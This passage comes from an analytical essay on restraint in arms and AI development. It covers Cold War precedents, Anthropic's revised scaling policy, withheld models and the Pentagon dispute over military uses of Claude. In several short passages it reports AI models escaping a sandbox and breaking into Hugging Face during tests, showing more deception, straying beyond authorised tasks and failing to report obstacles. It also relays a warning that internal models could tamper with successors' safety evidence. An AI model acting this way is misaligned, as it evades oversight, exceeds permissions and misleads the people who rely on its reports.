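Sharing would in theory solve this problem, but Gorbachev didn't believe that the United States would share. When he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he pointed out that the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for oil wells or dairies. His doubts were reasonable, because Reagan would leave office long before the shield was ready, and his successor might refuse to hand it over. Knowing exactly how the shield worked would also make it easier to get past, so the American military would have had good reason to object. The meeting ended without an agreement (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Reagan and Gorbachev*, 2018).

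The Soviet government also thought the research would produce new weapons. In its December 1986 statement on testing, it said the United States was developing lasers powered by nuclear explosions, which could hit targets in space and on Earth.

When relations improved, the idea became easier to discuss. In 1991 Bush proposed cooperation on limited missile defences. Gorbachev agreed to talks and suggested a joint system for early warning of attacks. In January 1992 Yeltsin proposed a global defence system that Russia and the United States would build and run together, but they never built it.

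The United States had been more open about locks on nuclear weapons. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from working unless someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and American officials spoke about them publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit its own. A lock on a Soviet warhead makes Americans safer too, because it reduces the risk of a rebellious officer or a thief setting the weapon off. It does almost nothing to help the Soviet Union win a war, though a government that trusts its locks might be willing to station weapons in more places.

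Officials could also explain what a lock was for without revealing how to defeat it. This distinction still mattered in 1991, when Bush proposed cooperation on keeping warheads safe and under control. According to Koch, Gorbachev seemed willing to discuss the technology but not how the Soviet military handled its weapons.

Among shared cyber defences, a patch comes closest to being purely defensive because it mainly protects whoever installs it, although it also reveals the flaw it fixes. A model that finds and exploits flaws can more easily be used to attack.

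### Was restraint a mistake when the rival cheated?

Giving up biological weapons may have done the United States little harm, even though the Soviet programme makes it look like the clearest case of a state suffering for its restraint. American officials had judged these weapons unpredictable and of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. If they were right, the United States would have gained little by keeping its programme, even if it had known about the Soviet one. Keeping it would also have made it harder to ask other countries to give up such weapons.

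The United States made its more serious mistakes after giving up biological weapons. It accepted a treaty without inspections and then had poor intelligence about whether the Soviet Union was complying. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been badly prepared for a biological attack. The danger was greater for America's allies than for the United States because, according to Leitenberg, Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach any American state except Alaska.

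The American officials Koch cites made a similar argument about 1991. They said they had been willing to cut the weapons anyway, so even an incomplete Russian response was better than nothing. The Soviet moratorium of 1985 was different because the Soviet military believed it needed the tests. The Soviet Union gave up more than the United States did in any of the other cases and got the least direct response.

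This fits poorly with the theory that a first step is more convincing when it involves a larger sacrifice. In 1963 and 1991 the rival responded to fairly small sacrifices because it already wanted a similar result. The larger Soviet sacrifice failed because the United States didn't want a similar result. Five cases can't disprove the theory, but they suggest that a rival's own interests may matter more than the size of the sacrifice.

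The five cases are also a selected group. Historians remember dramatic successes and betrayals, and a state that quietly decides not to build a weapon may leave no public record. Four of the five cases involve the same two superpowers, each of which had enough nuclear weapons to survive a good deal of cheating by the other. Two good results out of five therefore don't show that restraint works 40% of the time.

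Restraint is also harder to check with software than with most of these weapons. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, and inspectors can count missiles. A trained AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy in secret, and running it to find flaws leaves nothing like fallout or debris. Outsiders can see large data centres but not what the computers inside are doing. The biological programme is the closest precedent, because it used skills and equipment that also had civilian purposes.

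Restraint with software is also easier to reverse. The United States took until 2003 to finish the cuts it promised in 1991, and it couldn't have quickly rebuilt the warheads it destroyed. A company that withholds a model still has it and can release it within hours. That makes holding back less risky for the company, but it also gives rivals less reason to believe the restraint will last.

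## What happened when AI companies held back for safety?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for preventing the worst harms from AI. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, but in the following months both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld or delayed particular models.

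### The promise and its removal

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter filters and guard the model better against theft. The company described the safeguards for its next few models in detail and left those for much stronger models largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) says these rules pushed its staff to build better filters, which it began using in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

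Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when AI was advancing so fast and competitors were pressing ahead.

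Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had arrived before the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by setting easy requirements for its next models, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

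The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI check them for problems. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, but won't commit to meeting it alone. Under that standard, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

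### What version 3.4 still requires

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which dates from July, according to the company's policy page as updated on 2 December 2026. Under this version, Anthropic must keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and share the full text with at least 200 employees. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the independent trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

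Anthropic's other goals are non-binding, but it publicly grades its progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals, on finding weaknesses in its own filters, almost three months early.

An appendix contains the conditional commitments, which depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
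| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic could still choose to pause in such a race, and it says in the policy that it would strongly consider doing so.

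The first two commitments apply only to a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that it was ahead, or strong evidence that all its rivals were careful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise to delay when in the lead probably doesn't apply.

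Anthropic also decides when it has crossed the threshold, and it has revised the definition twice since February. Outside reviewers can publicly dispute its judgement but can't make it stop. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

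### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Critics say that Anthropic broke its promise to pause, which other people had relied on. Amodei provides some evidence for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who turned down another job because of that promise has reason to feel misled.

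The timing also supports the critics, because Anthropic had kept the promise while doing so was fairly easy and removed it when keeping it might soon have become difficult. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, the company wrote that its newest model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

However, Anthropic had always described the policy as open to change, and the promise was never quite unconditional. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The footnote weakens the claim that people could rely on Anthropic to pause whatever happened. It also weakens Anthropic's explanation, because the company could already lower its safeguards if a careless rival pulled ahead. The difficulty of meeting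 the highest security standards is a better explanation, since the old policy could have stopped Anthropic even when no rival was reckless.

Defenders of the change argue that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic made this case again in June 2026, when, according to Quartz, it said that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and added that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

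This argument is strong against a long pause but weak against a short one. A company that stopped for a year would almost certainly lose its lead. But the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic within a few months are American companies, and OpenAI, at least, has also held models back. The Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose safeguards are generally weaker, were four to eight months behind for most of 2026, so a six-week pause would not have put them in front. Amodei also accepts that a company can have some influence on others without leading them. Anthropic had good reason to withdraw an open-ended promise, but it could have promised instead to stop for a limited time, such as two months. Version 3.4 contains no such promise for when the race is close.

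### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has also contained an exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

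The requirement to have stronger safeguards than a rival offers little protection if the rival's safeguards are weak enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so almost any safeguard would meet the requirement. The test of overall risk offers more protection, but OpenAI carries it out itself.

OpenAI still used the framework in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI then tightened its controls on Astra, even as open-weight models improved. But Astra could do things that no openly available model could, so a careless rival's weaker model gave OpenAI little justification for relaxing Astra's safeguards. The tighter controls therefore don't show that OpenAI has given up the exception.

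Other companies made their restraint depend on rivals in different ways. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of safety measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its strictest measures for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta might therefore not apply those measures to a model if someone else had already released an equally dangerous one.

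OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's appendix also treat uncertainty about a rival's caution differently. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has released a dangerous system without them, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Companies seldom have good evidence about one another's unreleased models, so OpenAI's rule should lead to more restraint if OpenAI applies it honestly.

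### How rivals responded to Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, nine weeks later. It therefore delayed most uses briefly but restricted hacking for much longer.

By late April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in one AISI test, though not in developing exploits. In June, OpenAI criticised the idea of leaving powerful defensive tools to a few organisations and widened access to its own. This looks more like competition than matching restraint, although OpenAI adopted a similar control by vetting its users.

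In September OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach by limiting Astra's strongest hacking features to a small group of testers. Its reasons included early test results on Astra and an evaluation in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own alarming experience probably influenced it more than Anthropic's example did.

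Moonshot moved further away from restraint by publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But it also announced a cut to the model's hacking data, which suggests that it felt some pressure to appear careful.

Amodei believes that good examples spread, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea but notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He also objects that a company trying to lead on both safety and capability encourages its rivals to speed up as well as to be careful. Events since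 April fit both views, because OpenAI's access rules came to resemble Anthropic's while OpenAI's models kept improving quickly.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal researchers had raised safety concerns, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

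OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a new model, and they could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 during the delay, but OpenAI didn't fall behind in hacking ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the models that beat AISI's hardest range.

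OpenAI may also have been short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan earlier in September. If that shortage lasted, a new model would have added less revenue than usual, so waiting would have cost less. But there is no evidence that the shortage caused the decision, and the failed tests are enough to explain it.

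The delay had a modest benefit, since OpenAI avoided releasing a model that it considered worse. According to OpenAI's launch post, the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

OpenAI had begun asking for a wider slowdown before it shelved the model. An article published on 9 September was titled *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after announcing its own slowdown in August, which gave its rivals good reason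 to doubt how much it was slowing.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei (2026) had also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to limit the pace of improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

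*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about 70% of a two-month lead. Anthropic also gave up some of its capacity to build models by reassigning technical staff to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

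Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the training delay. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One morning's trading in such a new stock is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Some buyers may have been influenced more by rumours from the previous weekend, which Anthropic has not confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

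The six-week delay did not satisfy Anthropic's critics in the safety community. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Some of the researchers thought Anthropic had brought the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with little human help. The delay could postpone that danger but not remove it.

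Still, Anthropic held back when its policy no longer required it to, which supports its claim that a company can do so without a binding promise. This doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back if it had much more to lose, which the 2023 promise was meant to ensure. It is too early to know whether rivals will use the six-week delay to overtake Anthropic. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common limits on AI, but OpenAI did not match the delay.

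### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought their companies could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders' accounts, so it can't show how many employees held each view, but people who work with unreleased models know things about them that outsiders can't.

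Keeping a model internal stops the public from misusing it, but risks remain because the company's own staff can still run it every day. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during testing. Someone could also steal an unreleased model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic's policy warns that a model with wide access inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

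A company that releases nothing can still race by using its best model to speed up research on the next one, and its rivals may not find out for months. Version 3.4 reduces this secrecy a little by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. However, Anthropic decides when the 30 days begin.

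In November Anthropic also said that it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested legislating a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait is one of the few restraints that apply to a company's own use of its models. It covers only capabilities research, so staff can use the model for other work immediately.

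## What happened when AI companies refused military uses?

A company can also show restraint by selling a model but forbidding some uses of it, as Google and Anthropic both did with the US military. Google promised in 2018, under pressure from its staff, not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in 2025. Anthropic refused two military uses in February 2026, and the Department of Defense responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain.

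### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that recognised objects in the footage, using TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning library. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. After the work became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. The protesters feared the software would help the military choose targets, even if a person reviewed the images.

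On 1 June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Six days later it published a set of AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

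Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and by May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have slowed the project for a while, but the Pentagon could still use TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, because anyone could download it.

Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together, including on national security. Google's new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law, but they rule out much less than the old promise because many weapons are lawful. Google also had a commercial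 reason to drop the promise. Five months later, the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Unlike the protesters at Google, Anthropic wanted military work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, details the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of checks. In July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive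 hacking, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He opposed mass surveillance mainly because of values and gaps in the law. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He opposed fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, mainly because current models made too many mistakes, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. He offered to work with the department on making such weapons more reliable, but it did not accept.

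In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security.

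On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others already relying on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. The company said it affected only customers' use of Claude directly in contracts with the department (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

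### Should a supplier set limits?

The department's first argument is that the elected leaders and laws that govern the armed forces should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can't remove the head of a software company. Under private limits, an officer would have to ask whether an action is lawful and then whether the supplier allows it. Emil Michael, the senior official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. That call could take too long during an attack.

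The department also argued that it couldn't depend on a model whose maker might object to its operations. It was particularly concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record link this questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander may still reasonably worry about the next operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

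Anthropic's main argument is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. The company that trains and tests a model knows a great deal about how it fails, and Amodei told the department that the limits reflected this knowledge. He accepted that the military makes military decisions. He said that the limits covered two broad kinds of use and that Anthropic had never tried to block particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey it would not protect people enough.

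Anthropic's case is stronger on reliability than on surveillance, because a developer has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have, though it can still refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. The department has good reason to want dependable tools, and ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from its contractors' products. That supports excluding Claude from military systems, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's initial order that contractors also stop using Claude for unrelated commercial work.

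The department's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation had little technical basis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems, or see how the department used it. Both of Anthropic's limits on the department's use existed only in the contract. But Anthropic could change how the next version behaved, and the department would eventually need new versions.

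### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits. But OpenAI also accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected, which allows use for "all lawful purposes".

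The contract passages that OpenAI published are looser than its list. They say that the model won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, this wording doesn't forbid using the model to direct it. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing but doesn't ban them.

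OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps its own filters, and involves security-cleared staff in the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. It also says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes couldn't loosen the limits. These controls give OpenAI more practical power over military use than Anthropic had. The department accepted from OpenAI the kind of technical control it had feared from Anthropic, perhaps because OpenAI had agreed to the department's contract term.

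On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. Outsiders can't easily check whether the limits work, as The Intercept (2026) soon pointed out. Records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit show that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

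### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary sabotages or subverts a national security system | Any person manipulates a product so as to deny its function, as the majority read the law |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
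| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government justified the designation only with a four-page memo, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as hostile, because Michael was still negotiating after the designation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

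The majority in Washington thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views. They held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, so Anthropic could be a risk even if it shaped Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions". At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority also stressed how unpredictable AI is. That concern applies equally to the models replacing Claude. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

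The rulings don't directly contradict each other on the law, because the 2018 act defines risk more broadly. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In late 2026 the department could still exclude Claude from its supply chain.

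On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

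### What the refusals changed

The military lost a supplier but kept access to advanced AI. Google's Gemini was already on its AI portal, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Replacing Claude still took effort. In early March the Defense Department ordered its removal within 180 days, but on 11 September officials still expected to finish moving classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

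It is less clear whether the refusals prevented the uses the companies objected to. Palantir and others continued the work Google left. In Anthropic's case, there is no public evidence that another company has supplied AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says its agreement prevents both. The department may never have planned to use Claude for either purpose. OpenAI says officials told the company that they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to conduct it.

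Anthropic's refusal may have improved OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added a clause on bought data that addressed the example Amodei had made public four days earlier. The timing suggests some influence, although OpenAI was also facing criticism of its own deal. But the department kept its general demand that suppliers allow any lawful use, and the September ruling weakens other suppliers' position unless the full appeals court intervenes. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

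Anthropic's losses are hard to measure. The department cancelled its contracts, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The dollar estimates come from Anthropic itself, which is a party to the case. It told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and later said the designation had already cost it billions in business.

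Contractors may continue to leave Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The refusal also won Anthropic some unusual allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google, while Thayer filed the only listed brief for the government. This support may help with recruitment, but the court ruled against the company. Google suffered less for its refusal in 2018 because the Pentagon found other suppliers without trying to punish it. Google later returned to military work.

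Anthropic also had a model, Mythos, that the government still wanted. In April 2026, while the department was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model, according to news reports. A supplier whose product has no close substitute can probably refuse some uses with less harm to itself than one that is easy to replace.

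### How governments treat restraint in military AI

Governments have been reluctant to accept firm limits themselves. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Canada, France, Germany and Britain signed, but the United States and China did not.

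The US position had changed. The United States had endorsed statements at the first two summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, while China endorsed only the first. In 2023 the United States also launched its own non-binding declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries joined. Hegseth's January 2026 memo took a different view of responsible AI, calling for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Some delegates in Spain also thought strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate to sign.

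The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments wanted responsible limits but feared ending up more restricted than their adversaries. The declaration did little to solve this. It had no inspections or penalties, so a state could sign it and still develop the same weapons, and the two countries with the most advanced AI had not signed.

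China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition covers only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once they start. The ban would therefore not cover any weapon with a working off switch. US policy also permits autonomous weapons if they pass its reviews and tests. Both governments have therefore left themselves free to develop the kind of weapons that Anthropic thinks current models are too unreliable to control.

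In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrower limit, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification, but each side has a strong interest in following it even if the other doesn't, because a mistaken launch by its own AI could bring nuclear retaliation.

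## Do shared or conditional limits work better than acting alone?

A company or state that fears falling behind can promise to hold back on the condition that its rivals do too. This should be easier than making the open-ended promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026, and many people who build AI want something like it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan both signed, but by December they disagreed in public about what to measure.

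### Three developers and one limit

Suppose developers A, B and C are racing. Whenever one holds back, the lower risk of disaster is worth 2 to each of the three, but the one that holds back loses sales and competitive position worth 3.

| Who holds back | Payoff for each that holds back | Payoff for each that races |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| One | −1 | 2 |
| Two | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | – |

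Whatever the others do, a developer gets 1 more by racing, so all three race and get nothing. A conditional commitment changes this in four steps:

1. A writes down a limit, such as not training a model above a certain ability, and names B and C as the rivals who must accept it.
2. A signs. The signature has no effect yet, so A keeps racing.
3. B and C decide whether to sign. Once all three have signed, the limit binds them from the same day.
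4. An outside body checks on them, and a breach by one releases the other two. The body has to find the breach before cheating pays.

Signing has little downside for A. If B or C refuses, A keeps racing and gets 0, the same as if it hadn't signed. If both sign, A gets 3. Customers and investors learn that A would accept a slowdown, but A can't end up holding back alone. Signatures are also easier to verify than a rival's intentions, which Anthropic has to judge under its own conditional clauses. However, a signature doesn't prove that a company will keep its word.

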